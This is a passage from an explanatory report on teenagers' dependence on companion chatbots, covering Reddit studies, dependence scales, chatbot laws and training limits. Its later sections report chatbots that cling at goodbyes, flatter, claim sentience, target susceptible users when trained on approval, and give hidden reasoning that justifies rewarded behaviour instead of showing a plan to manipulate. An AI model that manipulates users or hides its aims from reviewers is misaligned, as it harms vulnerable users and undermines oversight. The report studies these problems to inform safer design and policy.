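| Component | Meaning | What the posts described, as a share of all 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The activity clashes with other parts of life, or with the wish to stop | Frustration with their own use, 18.9%; putting the app before everything else, 12.6%; worry about their use, 8.5% |
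| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Attachment to characters, 13.5%; obsessive use, 9.4%; damaged or neglected relationships, 7.6% |
| Withdrawal | Distress when unable to do it | Upset about updates, 6.9%; trying similar sites, 1.9%; thinking about the app after quitting, 1.6% |
| Tolerance | Needing more of it for the same effect | Casual use that became serious, 4.1%; increasing use, 1.6% |
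| Relapse | Going back after stopping | Quitting and returning, 4.7% |
| Mood modification | Doing it to change how one feels | Using the app to feel better, 4.1% |

A post could fit several descriptions, so adding up the shares doesn't give a total for each component.

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from the 60 posts by teenagers frustrated with their use, many of whom wanted to stop and couldn't, and the 15 posts about quitting and coming back. One teenager had skipped classes to use the app. Another had repeatedly deleted it and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. These accounts closely resemble impaired control over gaming. Descriptions of resentment over a company's changes, or of casual use becoming serious, are much weaker evidence, because many people resent losing something they like and most hobbies start casually.

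Teenagers gave emotional reasons for starting to use the app more often than creative ones. They described it as a way of coping in 39 posts and mentioned loneliness in 24, compared with 10 posts for creativity and 8 for boredom or entertainment. Someone who starts for company and later becomes dependent may have been unhappy long before using the app.

Namvarpour and colleagues also looked at how teenagers stopped or cut down. In 40 posts, teenagers said they had realized the app was doing harm, and in 36 they asked for advice on quitting, which is better evidence that they wanted to stop than that they had. In 18 posts, teenagers had used the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. In another 17 posts, teenagers had left because new content filters made the conversations dull.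 But changes to the site also upset people, especially those who lost a favourite character.

### Three types of use and different ways out

Shen and colleagues found similar accounts in a broader set of 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums. They did not select for age, so many of the writers may be adults. Their main addition is a division into three types:

- In escapist roleplay (125 entries), the user becomes absorbed in fictional worlds, often with several characters. Some of these users already had a habit of excessive daydreaming, which the chatbot made more vivid.
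- With a pseudosocial companion (86 entries), the user becomes attached to the chatbot as a friend or partner. Loneliness was a common theme.
- In an epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries), the user asks one question after another and can't stop looking things up.

The remaining 110 entries had no clear type. The first two types also overlap, because a story can contain a romance, so the researchers had to choose the main type when an entry fit both.

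Different things seemed to help different users. Among people absorbed in roleplay, replacing it with writing, drawing, gaming or another hobby helped in 18 of 19 reports. Making real connections helped in all four reports from people attached to a companion, but in none of the three from people absorbed in roleplay. The most common approach was simply trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app. It helped in 13 reports and failed in 15.

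The result for real connections is striking but rests on seven reports. If the type of use made no difference, the chance that the four of seven people who benefited would be exactly the four with companions is 1 in 35. That would be fairly persuasive if the researchers had predicted this result in advance, but they were exploring many combinations of types and strategies, and a few clean splits are likely to occur by chance. The finding is consistent with the teenagers' loss of interest in Character.AI once they had more company.

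Posts like these show that some people feel unable to stop using chatbots and that some of them neglect school, sleep or friends, but they don't show how common this is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for the language of addiction and attachment, so their sample was bound to contain a lot of both. The 291 accounts equal about one for every 8,600 of the forum's 2.5 million members, but that isn't a rate of dependence, because most people who struggle never write about it and many members are adults.

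The shares in the table have a similar weakness. The 4.7% figure for relapse counts only teenagers who wrote about it, and others may have relapsed without mentioning it. Reports of recovery are also skewed, because someone who lost interest without effort has little reason to post. Nobody can tell from a post whether chatbot use caused the writer's low mood or was a response to it.

### Which adolescents prefer a warmer chatbot

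An experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selected posts, though it tests something much narrower than dependence. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The children and parents all read two short conversations, in random order, in which a pupil complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot says it cares and will always be there to listen. In the transparent version, it is supportive but points out that AI has no feelings, and it talks about what students in general experience.

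| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational chatbot | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent chatbot | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who wanted neither. Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 compared with 2.83 on a five-point scale), more human-like and more trustworthy. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful. But that difference was 0.41 points, larger than the statistically significant 0.31-point difference in trust. The study therefore doesn't show that a company could remove the warmth without making the chatbot seem less helpful.

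Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, but depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. On the anxiety scale, where the reference population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the group that preferred the relational chatbot scored 51.3, which is about average, while the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent one scored 44.9, which is below average. The paper presents the group differences as a sign that relational chatbots appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents, but the anxiety scores suggest a milder reading.

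Participants in this study read transcripts rather than talking to a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure dependence. The pupil's lines also differed between the two conversations, and the pupil sounded slightly more distressed at the start of the relational one. The preference for warmth matches the result of the month-long trial with British adults, but reading a transcript can't show whether an 11-year-old would return to a warm chatbot every night or find it hard to stop.

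### Whether distress comes before dependence

Following adolescents over time is a better way to find out whether distress leads to dependence or the reverse. In their September 2026 review, Nagata, Hur and colleagues still described such evidence as especially limited and discussed only one longitudinal study of adolescents' moods and AI dependence. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed Chinese pupils in spring 2022 and again that autumn. They analysed the 3,843 pupils who answered both times, whose average age was 13.

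They used the same kind of cross-lagged model that researchers have applied to gaming disorder. Each estimate shows how far a difference of one standard deviation in the spring predicted a difference in the autumn, after adjusting for where the pupil had started:

| In the spring | In the autumn | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More depression | More AI dependence | 0.104 |
| More anxiety | More AI dependence | 0.078 |
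| More AI dependence | More depression | 0.018, not significant |
| More AI dependence | More anxiety | 0.018, not significant |

The published p-value for the effect of dependence on depression implies a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, which is compatible with little or no average effect over half a year, but not with a large one. The direction matches what Falcione and Weber found for gaming, where distress predicted later symptoms more reliably than the reverse.

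Huang and colleagues also asked why pupils used AI. Depressed pupils became more likely to use it to escape problems or to avoid being alone, and pupils with those motives became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not predict dependence. This supports the idea that dependence begins as a way of coping, but the motives explain little of the link between depression and dependence. The path through escape is about 0.008 (0.072 × 0.115), roughly 8% of the 0.104 estimate for depression.

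A larger problem is that the questionnaire grouped voice assistants such as Siri, chatbots and social robots together as "AI". OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, so most of the answers must concern much simpler products. Talking to a smart speaker has little in common with spending nights in a romance with a Character.AI character. The study is good evidence that unhappy adolescents were drawn to AI even then, but it only weakly supports the claim that today's companion chatbots do no harm.

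Two other recent studies also did not follow adolescents over time. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced emotional abuse were more dependent on AI, and that anxiety accounted for a small part of the link, but it surveyed them only once. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed its older participants three times. More dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn was associated with fewer anxiety symptoms. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects anyone, and suspect that their questionnaire partly measured heavy use of AI for coursework.

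### What the questionnaires measure

The Chinese study reports that 17.1% of the pupils were dependent on AI in the spring and 24.2% in the autumn, but its cut-off for dependence was very low. Pupils rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and Huang and colleagues classed anyone who averaged above 2 as dependent. A pupil who mildly disagreed with four statements (2) and mildly agreed with one (3) would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The answers to individual statements are more informative. In the autumn, 19.9% reported losing control over their use and 15.5% reported withdrawal symptoms, but the study did not establish how many had both or whether their lives suffered.

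The five statements were adapted from questionnaires about smartphone addiction, a common practice. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from work on gaming, social media, computers and, in one case, fast food. Adapting a scale saves time, but researchers who do so assume that problematic chatbot use resembles problematic use of games or phones.

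The borrowed questions often don't match what a study claims to measure. Dagnino and colleagues distinguish between addiction-like behaviour, overreliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. They classified the questions in seven studies that set out to examine overreliance and found that only two clearly measured it. Three measured addiction-like behaviour instead, and the other two mixed several things. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* uses "AI dependence" to mean excessive reliance on AI in academic work, which would include a student who can't write her essays without it.

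A single score that combines affection, preference and impaired control can make very different people look alike. One questionnaire in the review includes the statements that ChatGPT is like an intimate friend, that the person always prefers it for finding information, and that it is difficult to stop using. Suppose each answer scores from 1 to 5. A girl who is fond of ChatGPT and always prefers it for research, but stops easily, gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. A boy who has no affection for it, but always prefers it for looking things up and can't stop, gets 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. A study that used only the total would put them in the same group, although only the boy shows impaired control.

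People can also feel dependent on chatbots without scoring as dependent on a scale. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 said they felt dependent. Yet this group's overall score on every dependence scale was on the "disagree" side. Their median answer to a statement about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without a chatbot was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else.

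Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss what dependence is like for young adults. In their written answers, participants described turning to a chatbot first for nearly everything, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions. Some felt that their skills were fading. One programmer reported getting worse at coding while spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Participants who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but the two groups did not differ significantly in session length.

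The mismatch could equally mean that the scales work and that the participants didn't mean "dependent" in the clinical sense. People who don't feel distressed without a chatbot may rely on it heavily without being clinically dependent. The participants' median answer leaned towards disagreeing that they relied on chatbots too much, so many may have meant "dependent" in the way that someone depends on a car to get to work. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, and all were adults, so the results are of limited use for judging how well a scale would detect dependence in a 14-year-old who can't stop talking to a chatbot character.

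Both readings are reasons not to use these scales to estimate how many adolescents are dependent. Even an accurate questionnaire would produce many false positives if dependence is uncommon, as the screening calculation for gaming disorder showed. A more basic problem is that researchers have hardly begun to compare the chatbot scales with clinical interviews, and clinicians have no agreed condition to look for.

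### Whether to call it an addiction

Shen and colleagues argue that dependence on chatbots is an addiction. Of their 334 entries, 197 described symptoms. Among those, 55% described a preoccupation with chatbots, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. The researchers also see the reinforcement typical of addiction, since people sought both pleasure and relief from loneliness or stress. They accept that treating ordinary behaviour as an illness does harm, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed does too. They add that experts still dispute the gaming diagnosis, even though it is in ICD-11, but few doubt that some gamers need help.

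Critics reply that there is too little evidence of lasting consequences or impaired lives. Milton and colleagues, citing a 2025 critique by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, warn that clinical language can make normal chatbot use look like a disorder. Huang and colleagues go further and call excessive panic about AI dependence unnecessary at present, but their study was conducted before ChatGPT and cannot support that much reassurance. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents' dependency on AI, draws on a different explanation, the theory that people use technology heavily to make up for what their lives lack, not because the technology itself is addictive.

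Matching posts to the six components doesn't establish that the users are addicted, because the components also fit experiences that nobody would treat as a disorder. A 16-year-old in love thinks about her boyfriend all day, feels better when he writes, is miserable when he is away, neglects her homework and goes back to him after two break-ups. She shows at least five of the six components. Specialists who assessed the criteria for gaming disorder had the same concern about tolerance and escape. The problem is greater for companion chatbots because users may experience the chatbot as a person, and missing someone is a normal part of a relationship.

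Still, a teenager who skips classes to talk to a chatbot and can't stop despite wanting to has impaired control and is harmed by it, so the critics are wrong if they mean that nobody is. There is no reliable evidence of how many such teenagers there are, how long the problem lasts, or whether treating an underlying depression would end it. Many adolescents who meet the criteria for gaming disorder no longer meet them at the next survey, and nobody has followed dependent chatbot users closely enough to know whether the same is true of them.

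A new diagnosis therefore seems premature, and the word "addiction" is best reserved for cases where a clinician has found loss of control and serious impairment. To justify a diagnosis, researchers would need to interview adolescents who say they can't stop and equally heavy users who say they can, repeating the interviews over at least a year. They would also need to check whether one label fits both a boy absorbed in his own stories and a girl who has replaced her friends with a character. Meanwhile, a doctor or school counsellor can ask either of them about sleep, schoolwork, friends and failed attempts to cut down, and can offer help without deciding whether the problem is an addiction.

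## Which limits on product design the evidence supports

A limit on a product's design affects every user, including the many who have no problem, so it needs evidence that it changes behavior and that the change helps. Governments have tried several such limits on games and gambling, and American states are now writing similar ones for chatbots.

### Chatbot laws in December 2026

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists chatbot laws in 15 US states. The most detailed is California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The governor signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)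 gives the start dates for Oregon's and Nebraska's laws.

| Law | Limits on use or design | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Reminders to minors every three hours | In force |
| New York | A reminder to all users every three hours that the chatbot is not human | In force |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | For minors: break reminders every three hours, no rewards meant to maximize time, no appeals to guilt when they leave | 1 January 2027 |
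| California, Adam's Law | For minors, by default: one hour a session, two hours a day, no notifications, no memory of earlier conversations | 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho and Nebraska | For minors: no points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals | 1 July 2027 |

Most of these limits are not yet in force, so nobody can measure their effects. Adam's Law also deletes the duties towards minors in California's earlier act, including the three-hour reminders. That deletion has no start date of its own, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the reminders seem to lapse six months before the new limits begin, unless another statute covers that period.

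In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. They would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and forbid companies from making dependence a design goal. The EU's AI Act, which sets no time limits, bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of age-related vulnerabilities when these distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

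### Time limits

China has placed the strictest limits on games. From November 2019, companies had to stop under-18s from playing online for more than 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before the change and the 11 weeks after it. It counted play as heavy if an account logged more than four hours a day on six days of a week.

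The share of accounts with heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%. Poland, Sweden and several other countries had larger rises over the same weeks, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase. Heavy play didn't fall in September 2021 either, when China cut the allowance for minors to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work. But their data did not include players' ages, and adults, whom the rule did not affect, probably did most of the playing. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2020. Suppose minors made up the same share of heavy players before the rule, and the rule stopped every one of them:

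heavy play after the rule = 0.77% × (1 − 0.064) = 0.72%

Ordinary variation would easily hide a fall of that size. The odds of heavy play were about 1.6 times as high in the last week of the study as in the first week after the rule. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule, so the minors' earlier share may have been larger, but even doubling it would only lower the result to 0.67%. The study shows that the rule did not transform Chinese gaming as a whole, but it provides very little evidence on whether minors played less.

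There is good reason to suspect that many minors got around the rule, since they could borrow an adult's account, disguise their location, or switch to games from small companies that ignored it. South Korea barred companies from serving online games to under-16s between midnight and early morning from 2011 until it repealed the law in 2021. One analysis that Zendle and colleagues cite suggested that playing time had not fallen, but it relied on players' own estimates.

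The limits in Adam's Law are gentler because a parent can change them, though a child can't change them on an account that isn't linked to a parent's. The daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots, so a child who uses chatbots from three companies could still spend six hours a day on them.

A cap on hours is also a poor way to address the problem. Two hours a day is 14 hours a week. If the two hypothetical gamers used a chatbot instead, the cap would cut the girl's 30 weekly hours by more than half, although she has no problem. It would hardly affect the boy, who plays 12 hours a week, mostly after midnight. A night-time limit would address his lost sleep more directly, but Adam's Law doesn't include one. Turning off notifications would at least prevent midnight alerts from drawing him back to the app, with little inconvenience to users.

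Gaming research therefore gives weak support to a daily cap, but gambling research gives better support to making any limit the default. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% chose to set a deposit limit. In another study, messages encouraging people to set one raised the share who did from 0.08% to 0.71%. Few teenagers would probably set a voluntary limit on chatbot use, and those who did might not be the ones who need it.

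### Breaks and reminders

Experiments on interrupting gambling have had mixed results. In a 2016 laboratory study by Blaszczynski and colleagues, 141 university students played a simulated card game and had to stop for three or eight minutes. Their craving to gamble rose after the break, and was higher after eight minutes than after three. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* discusses a theory that could explain this, in which people build a mental model of a habitual behaviour and feel driven to complete it if they are stopped partway. If that theory is right, a break needs to come with something that prompts people to reconsider.

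However, craving more doesn't necessarily mean gambling more. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, a randomized trial with real gamblers in Norway, found that the longer the forced break, the longer people then stayed away by choice. Most of the benefit faded when the trial ended and the usual 90-second break returned. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, also on Norwegian gamblers, found that a 15-minute break led to a disproportionately longer pause than breaks of 90 seconds or five minutes, and that people didn't bet more afterwards. Neither result shows that fewer people developed a gambling problem.

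The length of a break therefore matters, but Adam's Law, which limits a continuous session to one hour, doesn't specify how long a child must wait before starting the next one. Read literally, it would allow a company to let the child back in after a minute. The Norwegian trials moderately support a pause of about 15 minutes, though a teenager in the middle of a story may react differently from someone betting money. A warning ten minutes before the end would let the teenager finish the scene, which might reduce the urge to return.

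The three-hour reminders in other states are more like the pop-up messages on gambling machines than like forced breaks. Riley and colleagues reviewed nine studies of general pop-up messages and call the evidence mixed and inconclusive. In one experiment, messages asking players to reflect on their gambling slowed their betting during losing streaks but also led them to stake more. Messages with personal information did somewhat better. Online gamblers who had just played 1,000 games in a session had shorter sessions if they were told that very few people play that many than if they saw a general message. Telling roulette players how much they had spent also reduced gambling more than general messages did.

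A chatbot could tell a user, "You've been here for 50 minutes, and you planned to stay for 20." Adam's Law requires "usage reminders" for minors but doesn't specify their content.

A reminder after three continuous hours would also probably never have appeared in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. If the count restarts with each session, a girl who uses a companion app for 40 minutes five times a day would spend more than three hours on it without seeing a reminder. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot isn't human, according to Gluck and Fryc. Hourly reminders reach more of the heavy users.

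But these reminders are based on the assumption that users become attached because they forget they are talking to software. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health communication and media, dispute that assumption in a 2026 commentary. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence doesn't currently support it. Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in a chatbot because they believe something non-human won't judge or tease them. So reminding them that it isn't human could encourage their attachment.

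University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes researchers' concern that a lonely user may find the reminder distressing, and that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. The researchers expect the effect to depend on what the user is talking about. Their commentary argues for research and doesn't measure how often reminders help or harm.

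Gambling research can't settle the dispute over reminding users that a chatbot is a machine, because a message about money spent gives gamblers new information, while most chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine. There is a strong case for telling users who don't know once, but the evidence for repeating the reminder every hour is very weak. Companies required to repeat it should first test the wording on lonely users.

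### Random rewards

Belgium has banned paid loot boxes under its existing gambling law since 2018. Yet 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them in mid-2022, according to *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*. A newer study, *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*, found that companies also seem to advertise them widely in Belgium. Meschik and colleagues note that fines can reach €800,000, but these do little to deter companies if they don't expect to be fined.

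These findings show that Belgium enforced its ban badly, but not whether a well-enforced ban would reduce harm. The best evidence on that question, though fragile, is still the fall in problem gamblers' reported spending when *Heroes of the Storm* stopped selling loot boxes. The Netherlands plans its own ban, which could provide a better test if the government collects spending records before and after it takes effect.

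Some countries instead require companies to publish the odds. Meschik and colleagues report that critics often find these disclosures too opaque. Even a clear, accurate label giving a 1% chance of getting a character can leave out what buyers most need to know, which is how much they are likely to spend before they get it. Disclosure is inexpensive and fair to buyers, but there is little reason to expect it to protect someone who keeps buying despite knowing the odds.

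California considered a related rule for chatbots. The July 2025 draft of the California Assembly's *SB 243* would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging increased engagement or giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Legislators removed the rewards provision after negotiations, and Built In reports that some child safety advocates withdrew their support because of this and other changes. Adam's Law did not restore the provision.

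Other states have passed such bans. Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* bars companies from giving known minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" in order to increase engagement. Nebraska's law has a similar clause, according to PolicyRisk's *LB525*, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would apply the rule nationwide. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further. It covers rewards or affirmations "on a variable schedule or otherwise" if their purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximize time with the chatbot. On a plain reading, the two approaches treat some common features differently:

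| Feature offered to a minor | Idaho and Nebraska | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus points at random moments, to prolong chats | Illegal | Illegal |
| A badge for every tenth day in a row, to bring users back | Legal, because it is predictable | Probably illegal |
| Constant praise, to prolong chats | Probably legal | Illegal |
| Paid draws of random cards | Unclear, because each payment brings a card at once | Illegal if meant to prolong use |
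| Replies whose wording varies by chance | Legal | Legal without that purpose |

The fourth row matters most because a ban on rewards at unpredictable *intervals* may miss the paid draws in apps such as Linky, even though these are the feature most like loot boxes.

The evidence gives fairly good support for barring paid random draws for minors, mainly because of the financial harm, whether the app selling them contains a game or a chatbot. The support for banning free random points is weaker. Gaming research doesn't support any rule on the natural variation in a chatbot's replies, and none of these laws seems to impose one. Oregon's wider wording better covers predictable features such as streaks, but it requires proof of what the company intended. It could also raise doubts about harmless encouragement. A companion that congratulates a boy on finishing his homework is reinforcing behaviour,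 and a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to forbid that.

### Closing chatbots to minors

The most drastic limit is to bar minors, as Character.AI began to do for open-ended chats in November 2025. The teenagers' Reddit posts about the app predate the change, and nobody seems to have published a study comparing teenagers' sleep, mood or chatbot use before and after it. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had announced its bankruptcy, but the company had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, so the bankruptcy doesn't show how much the age limit cost it.

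Researchers could use an age limit of 18 to study the effects of exclusion. Users a few months below the limit should closely resemble users a few months above it, so a difference in sleep or loneliness between the two groups would be reasonable evidence of those effects. Researchers would also have to measure use of rival chatbots, because a teenager who loses access to one character may look for another elsewhere.

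Experience with gambling suggests that many people would get around age limits and self-exclusion. Zendle and colleagues cite a 2019 British survey in which 11% of 11- to 16-year-olds had gambled in the past week. Even people who ask for a ban often break it. In one programme that Riley and colleagues describe, about a third of gamblers who had barred themselves from venues went back and gambled in one of them. Exclusion may still help the people who comply, but the benefits will be smaller than if everyone did.

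Some lawmakers want to exclude minors anyway. A bill in the US Senate would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, though ABA Journal reported in spring 2026 that it had not reached the Senate floor. Adam's Law lets companies either exclude minors or serve them with the required protections. Another law California passed at the same time similarly requires social media companies either to remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll for under-16s or to keep those users out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the definition is so broad that the choice amounts to a ban, according to Lecher.

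The case for excluding minors from a product is stronger when the harmful feature can't be separated from it. Companies can remove card draws, notifications and streaks and still offer the chatbot. A romantic companion that a child can talk to for hours is harder to make safe by removing one feature. The evidence supports removing separable features first, because this takes much less away from teenagers who use chatbots without trouble than excluding them would.

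### Freedom, isolated teenagers and age checks

Teenagers who use chatbots heavily but can control their use have the strongest objection to time limits. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers use a chatbot for more than two hours a day, and 20 of those can't control their use. Another 10 have lost control but use it for less than two hours. A two-hour cap would restrict 80 teenagers who have no problem along with the 20 who do, and it would miss the other 10. A parent can lift the cap, but a 17-year-old using the chatbot to write a novel may not want to explain that to her father. A cap would be no better targeted for adults, who have a stronger claim to decide for themselves.

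The objection is much weaker against rules that protect a decision the user has already made. When a user writes goodbye, a rule against begging them to stay restricts only the company. Experiments on companion chatbots directly support such a rule, since manipulative replies kept people in the conversation. Oregon's version targets simulated distress and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, but it doesn't clearly cover the most effective tactic, a hint that there is one more thing to say. Adam's Law comes closer to covering it, because it requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks.

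Isolated teenagers who lose access to a chatbot may lose something more important than entertainment. A boy who is afraid to tell anyone at home that he is gay might be able to talk about it only with a chatbot, and taking it away doesn't give him a friend to talk to instead. But companionship from a chatbot may not relieve loneliness for long. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which lonely people sought company from chatbots, which may have made them lonelier over time. The study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and adults can usually look for company elsewhere more easily than a 14-year-old can.

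Adam's Law is meant to keep the chatbot available while discouraging dependence. Companies that serve minors must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging them from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult. The law explicitly allows information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but it doesn't specify what should happen if a child reaches the daily limit while describing thoughts of self-harm. A sensible company would end only the ordinary conversation at that point and keep crisis support open. If a company excluded minors altogether, it would have no conversations with them in which to notice the danger.

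A company can't treat minors differently without estimating everyone's age. Checking identity documents would collect sensitive data from adults as well. Adam's Law relies mainly on an age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store passes to the app, which reveals less. A company that prefers not to determine age can apply the children's protections to everyone. Neither kind of age check does much about a child using a parent's phone, and a child mistaken for an adult loses every protection that depends on age. This is a good reason to apply limits that are well supported and easy to adopt, such as not pleading with users who want to leave, to people of all ages.

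Industry groups also objected to the cost. California Assembly's *SB 1119* records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive, and another group thought it would burden startups disproportionately. The final law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from the independent audits it requires until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion apps, so the audits may miss many of the products of greatest concern.

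The different start dates could help researchers find out which limits work. Oregon's ban on engagement rewards begins six months before the narrower one in neighbouring Idaho. Researchers could ask teenagers in both states, before and after January 2027, how long they use chatbots and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. If companies change their products nationwide for simplicity, the comparison will not show whether Oregon's ban worked, so researchers would also need to record what each app changed. Usage logs that include users' age groups would help most. Researchers could not tell from 7 billion hours of Chinese gaming data whether a rule for minors had worked, because the data did not include players' ages.

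## Which limits on training the evidence supports

Rules on notifications or session length apply to a finished product. A company can also act earlier, by changing what it rewards in training, so that the chatbot never learns to cling to users. The research suggests six limits:

| Limit | Exact rule | Evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leave use out of the reward | No reward or label depends on whether the user wrote again, stayed longer or came back | Moderate |
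| Limit live approval | Thumbs, hearts and similar ratings have a small weight, and checks for honesty and safety can outweigh them | Fairly strong |
| Add later ratings | Users judge the chatbot again after several weeks, and the company uses those ratings to choose between versions | Moderate |
| Penalize clinging, guilt and flattery | Replies lose points for these behaviours | Strong for clinging at a goodbye, weaker for the rest |
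| Let conversations end | Once the user says goodbye or has what they came for, the best-scoring reply adds nothing to keep them | Fairly strong |
| Treat some users differently | Approval from minors and people who show signs of compulsive use does not train the model, and their chatbots face stricter penalties | Weak |

Nobody seems to have published a trial testing whether any of these limits reduces dependence. The last column rates only the evidence that each limit targets a real problem.

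### Taking retention out of the reward

Chai lengthened conversations using only records of when users stopped writing, and some of what keeps people writing is unhealthy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also went on longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Infatuated users may write more whatever the chatbot replies, so romantic messages may not cause the extra length. But a reward model trained to predict length would still learn the association and give romantic replies high scores.

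Deleting these labels from the training data is easy, but the rule also has to cover how a company chooses between finished versions. Otherwise, the company could train four versions without retention data and then release whichever brought the most people back. The rule would still let the company monitor retention to detect a faulty release.

Even then, rewarding approval can indirectly reward engagement. Suppose 10 of 100 users write 100 messages a day, the other 90 write five, and everyone rates one message in a hundred. The ten heavy users supply 69% of the ratings, so the chatbot learns mainly what they like. Giving each user equal weight would solve that problem, but the replies that please people would still overlap with the replies that bring them back. Meta chose hearts as a signal partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to be active later. A company could measure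 the overlap by training one version with the approval reward and one without, then reading conversations from the users whose activity differed most.

The main objection to this limit is that people often return because a product helps them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued immediate, low-cost support without judgement, and one could not afford therapy even at a reduced rate. Some also described dependency and kept using the chatbots despite worrying about it. Their visits reflected real help, a lack of alternatives and sometimes dependency, which can't be distinguished by counting visits.

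Session length is an even worse measure of value. OpenAI says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that longer conversations aren't necessarily better. There is a good case for leaving length out of the reward. The case against rewarding return visits is weaker, but they are too ambiguous to be a training target.

### Approval now and approval later

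Limiting the weight on live approval helps only if something else in the reward counts against harmful replies. Suppose a reply that encourages a bad decision earns g extra points of approval from a susceptible user, approval has weight v, and the other rewards deduct c points for the harm. Training favours the harmful reply when:

v × g > c

With g = 5 and c = 1, a weight of 0.3 favours the harmful reply (1.5 is more than 1) and a weight of 0.1 does not (0.5 is less than 1). If the other graders don't detect the harm, c is zero and any positive weight favours the harmful reply. They could easily miss harm to the small group of susceptible users whom the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to target.

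Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbots reason on a hidden scratchpad, the reasoning tended to justify whatever training had rewarded, so a developer looking for an explicit plan to manipulate users might find a plausible excuse instead.

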